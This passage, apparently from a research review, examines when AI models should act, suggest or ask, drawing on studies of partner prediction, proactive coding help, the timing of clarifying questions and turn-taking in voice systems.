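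The agents were usually in the middle of an action when their partner made a prediction, so the researchers scored each prediction in two ways. One counted either the current action or the next one as correct, and the other counted only the next. The table shows how many percentage points the larger Llama model gained from seeing its partner, first for the robot's predictions and then for the simulated human's.

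| What the agents knew about the home | Current or next action accepted | Only next action accepted |
|---|---|---|
| What they had seen | +14.4 / +14.0 | +7.2 / +6.4 |
| Everything | +8.6 / +6.6 | −0.3 / −2.8 |

At least half of the apparent improvement in prediction came from correctly saying that the partner was walking somewhere, which an agent can see without knowing what the partner will do on arrival. When only the next action counted, the best score was 35.4%, or 45.9% with complete knowledge of the home. Random guessing among the 9 to 14 types of action would score about 7% to 11%, so the models did learn something. But a prediction only had to name the type of action, such as picking something up, and not the object. None of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026, and the "human" was also a language model, so the results may not hold for a better model working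 with a person.

For *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected data from 25 pairs of people. In each pair, a guide had a map with a route on it, and a follower had to draw the same route on a map without one. They could communicate only by typing. Afterwards, both reviewed their own actions, 2,987 in all, and labelled what they had thought their partner intended at each moment. The researchers then tested how well six models could predict these labels from what had happened so far. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models, first for pairs in which the guide could see the drawing and then for pairs in which the guide could not.

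| Model | What the guide thought the follower intended | What the follower thought the guide intended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37% / 36% | 75% / 70% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 51% / 45% | 76% / 71% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on this dataset | 40% / 47% | 84% / 84% |

The scores for followers are less impressive than they look, because the labels mostly describe whether the partner had understood, not what the partner wanted to achieve. About 65% of the labels in the test sessions were "understood and aligned", so a program that always gave this answer would do fairly well. Only about 3% marked a misunderstanding, which is what an assistant most needs to notice, and a model could miss every such case and lose only about 3 points.

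GPT-5.5 also predicted the type of the follower's next action, such as drawing or sending a message, with 56% accuracy when the guide could see the drawing and 59% when the guide couldn't. Adding the follower's account of what they had been thinking raised each figure by only 2 percentage points. As in the household tasks, knowing more about a partner's current state helped little in predicting their next move.

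Yang and colleagues gave eight models a more practical test. They recorded 54 novices using software such as Photoshop and Excel, and asked the models to judge from the screen alone what state each person was in and what help they needed. The models reached only 44.6% when identifying which of nine states a person was in, and 55.0% when identifying the help needed. When the researchers supplied the person's true state and intention, the weakest model's score on help rose by 50.2 points. This shows that reading a person accurately would be valuable, although telling a model that someone is frustrated comes close to telling it that they need help.

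### When do suggestions help programmers?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Need Help?* that offering help on very weak evidence doesn't work so well in practice for a coding assistant. The threshold rule perhaps recommends doing so, because an unwanted suggestion takes only a moment to dismiss. They randomly assigned 65 students to one of three assistants that made suggestions without being asked, and each student also used an ordinary chat assistant that answered only when asked. The table compares two of the three. The third, which could also preview its changes in the code, fell between them on preference.

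| | Patient assistant | Eager assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait before a new set of suggestions | 20 s | 5 s |
| Suggestions in each set | 3 | 5 |
| Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | 18% | 11.6% |
| Students who preferred it to ordinary chat | 90% | 47% |
| Suggestions opened per task | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| Suggestions copied per task | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Students opened more of the eager assistant's suggestions but copied fewer, although neither difference was statistically significant. They did prefer it significantly less, and called it "distracting" and "annoying". The researchers changed the number of suggestions and the instructions to the model along with the wait, so timing alone may not explain the result. The ordinary chat assistant also couldn't see the student's code, so some of the increase in tests passed may have come from access to the code rather than from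 unprompted suggestions.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at which moments are suitable for offering help. Eighteen students worked with an assistant that could step in after six kinds of event, such as running the program or pausing for 30 seconds. Of the 398 times it stepped in, the students used its help 212 times (53.3%), ignored it 138 times (34.7%) and found it disruptive 48 times (12.1%). If ignored offers do no harm, help at these moments is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a disruption is less than about 4.4 times the benefit of a useful offer.

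The assistant did best after clear events. Students responded to 73.1% of its offers when they had just pasted in several lines of code, and to 66.7% when they had just run the program. Pauses were a poor guide to when to offer help, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. The assistant also treated comments and selected code as requests for help, but some students wrote comments as notes to themselves, and some selected code out of habit, to keep their attention on it.

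In Pu and colleagues' study, writing new code accounted for 32.7% of the disruptions, the largest share of any stage, but also for 38.2% of all interactions with the AI. Disruptions were therefore not unusually common at this stage, although Pu and colleagues conclude that help is most disruptive there. Disruptions were much rarer during debugging, which accounted for 26.4% of the interactions but only 7.3% of the disruptions.

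Professional developers also seem to welcome help when they finish a piece of work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 developers for five days in their normal jobs, during which an assistant made 229 offers of help.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Accepted the offer | Dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed a change | 155 | 52% | Not given |
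| After an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues attribute the low acceptance after rejected edits to the bad timing of offers made mid-task. Another possible explanation is that the AI had just made a mistake. People who stopped trusting a robot arm after a wrong guess might also have rejected a second offer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make the same offer at different moments.

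*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reports a two-week study of 18 people using a wellbeing assistant. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. This is good evidence that timing matters by itself, but it doesn't show designers how to recognize an appropriate moment. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers judged the timing of an offer of help by whether it suited what they were trying to do at that moment, not by which event had triggered it. They found offers less intrusive when they appeared as small icons that faded if ignored.

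### Does it matter when an agent asks?

An agent that works alone for a long time can go much further wrong than one that only makes suggestions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table for a quarterly report before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. To measure how the value of an answer depends on when it arrives, they removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it partway through. They did more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

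The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the instructions left out what to produce, and "input" means they left out which data to use.

| When the agent got the information | Tool use, goal | Tool use, input | Code repair, goal | Code repair, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
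| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through helped almost as much as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10%, and that asking in the second half is worse than not asking. Their code repair results don't support either conclusion, because learning the goal even 90% of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%.

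Agents may be able to rewrite code more easily than they can reverse a series of tool calls, which would fit the earlier finding that mistakes matter less when they are easy to undo. The difference could also be an artefact, because some code repairs took only one action, so the answer always came at the same point. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

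The researchers also let three of the models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The main experiment had found no reliable effect of timing on goal information for the simulated office tasks used in these sessions, so the delay may not have mattered, though the questions seem late. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, as people do when they repair a misunderstanding, while Claude's were broader. Yet GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The two models differ in too many other ways for this result to count against specific questions.

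Newer systems are better at deciding whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method, which asks whenever several draft programs behave differently, asks too many. *CONTRA*'s method writes a program for each possible answer to a question, runs the programs and keeps the question only if they behave differently. It chose questions better than the alternatives with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

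This is close to the rule for the hospital robot, which needed to ask only if its plans were about to diverge. An agent that writes code has an advantage over a robot because it can try each plan before asking and discard the results, while a robot can't fetch both medicines to see whether the choice matters.

These tests mostly leave out the person's side of the exchange. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent questions a client before it builds anything, but the client is another AI, and a third AI checks each answer for accuracy. Simulated clients don't get tired of questions or become unavailable, so an agent tuned on them will probably ask more than a real client would like.

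### Replying before the speaker has finished

Voice assistants most resemble the helper at the counter, because they have to respond within about a second while the evidence is still arriving. When a speaker pauses, they may have finished or be looking for a word. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test for systems that can listen and talk at once. The test includes 353 pauses during which the system should stay quiet and 119 finished turns after which it should reply.

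*CounselPlex* (2026) presents a cautious system for counselling that replied to 99.2% of finished turns, after an average of 0.988 seconds. It started talking in 6.6% of artificial pauses and 21.3% of pauses from real conversations, the lowest rates of any system compared. If someone pauses three times while explaining a problem, and each pause carries an independent 21.3% risk, the system has a 51% chance of interrupting at least once.

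Its caution did not help when users interrupted it. It took 1.056 seconds to respond, compared with 0.400 for a system called PersonaPlex, and its responses scored 3.07 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.21. The two systems were trained differently, so its slowness may not explain the lower relevance score, but *TASTE2* (2026) reports a trade-off between replying quickly and replying coherently.

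*HiThink Turn* (2026) provides the cleanest test of timing because it kept the model and its predictions the same and changed only when the system acted on them. One version waited for the user to finish interrupting, while the other could act as soon as the words so far showed what the user wanted. Acting early raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time in successful cases from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds.

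This is a strong result for acting on partial speech, but it comes from a favourable situation. The user has already begun to talk over the system, so stopping to listen carries little risk. Acting early on a pause is riskier. In one part of a competition, *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), a reply counts as a failure if it comes before the user's meaning is complete. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) measures how far a system's reply times are from those of people, so a system can lose marks for replying too fast as well as too slowly.

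### Which findings about people carry over?

The trade-off between acting early and waiting clearly carries over to assistants built on language models. It appears in speech, coding suggestions and clarifying questions, and researchers have varied the timing in all three. It is less clear whether these assistants share people's tendency to wait too long. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions late, but the eager coding assistant made suggestions too soon because its designers had set it to act early.

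So far, predicting a partner has not helped language models as it helps people. Sebanz and colleagues treated prediction as one of the foundations of joint action, but the language models in the household tasks did better by reacting to what they observed than by predicting. This difference may not be fundamental, because people rarely have to put a prediction into words before they move. A model that had learned through practice to anticipate its partner might benefit from prediction as people do.

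Findings about reading intentions from small cues carry over to assistants at best by analogy. A hand has to prepare for its next movement, but a programmer doesn't have to select a function before rewriting it, so the link between the cue and the goal depends on the programmer's habits. Running a program or committing a change is a better cue because it ends a step whatever those habits are.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps when partners can see each other's work. Pu and colleagues gave one version of their assistant a visible cursor, status messages, and separate conversations attached to lines of code. Students rated its disruptiveness at 3.78 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for an equally active version without these features, but the difference was not significant. They rated both as far more disruptive than an assistant that mostly waited for requests (1.56).

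In the map task, pairs felt they understood each other better when the guide could see the drawing, but their routes were no more accurate, averaging 65% compared with 67% for pairs without the shared view. A shared view may therefore reassure people more than it helps them, which would be a problem for an assistant that relies on users to notice its mistakes.

The Tower Game suggests that people would explain themselves less to a language model that appears to have understood them, but nobody seems to have tested this. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, the time students spent telling the assistant what they wanted did not differ reliably between the three versions, but the experiment didn't vary how sure the assistant seemed.

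Hedged help should carry over more easily, although none of these studies tested it directly. If it's unclear which kind of quarter the user means, an agent can still load the sales figures, check them for errors and write the code for the charts. It can then ask about the quarters, and the work will be useful whatever the answer.
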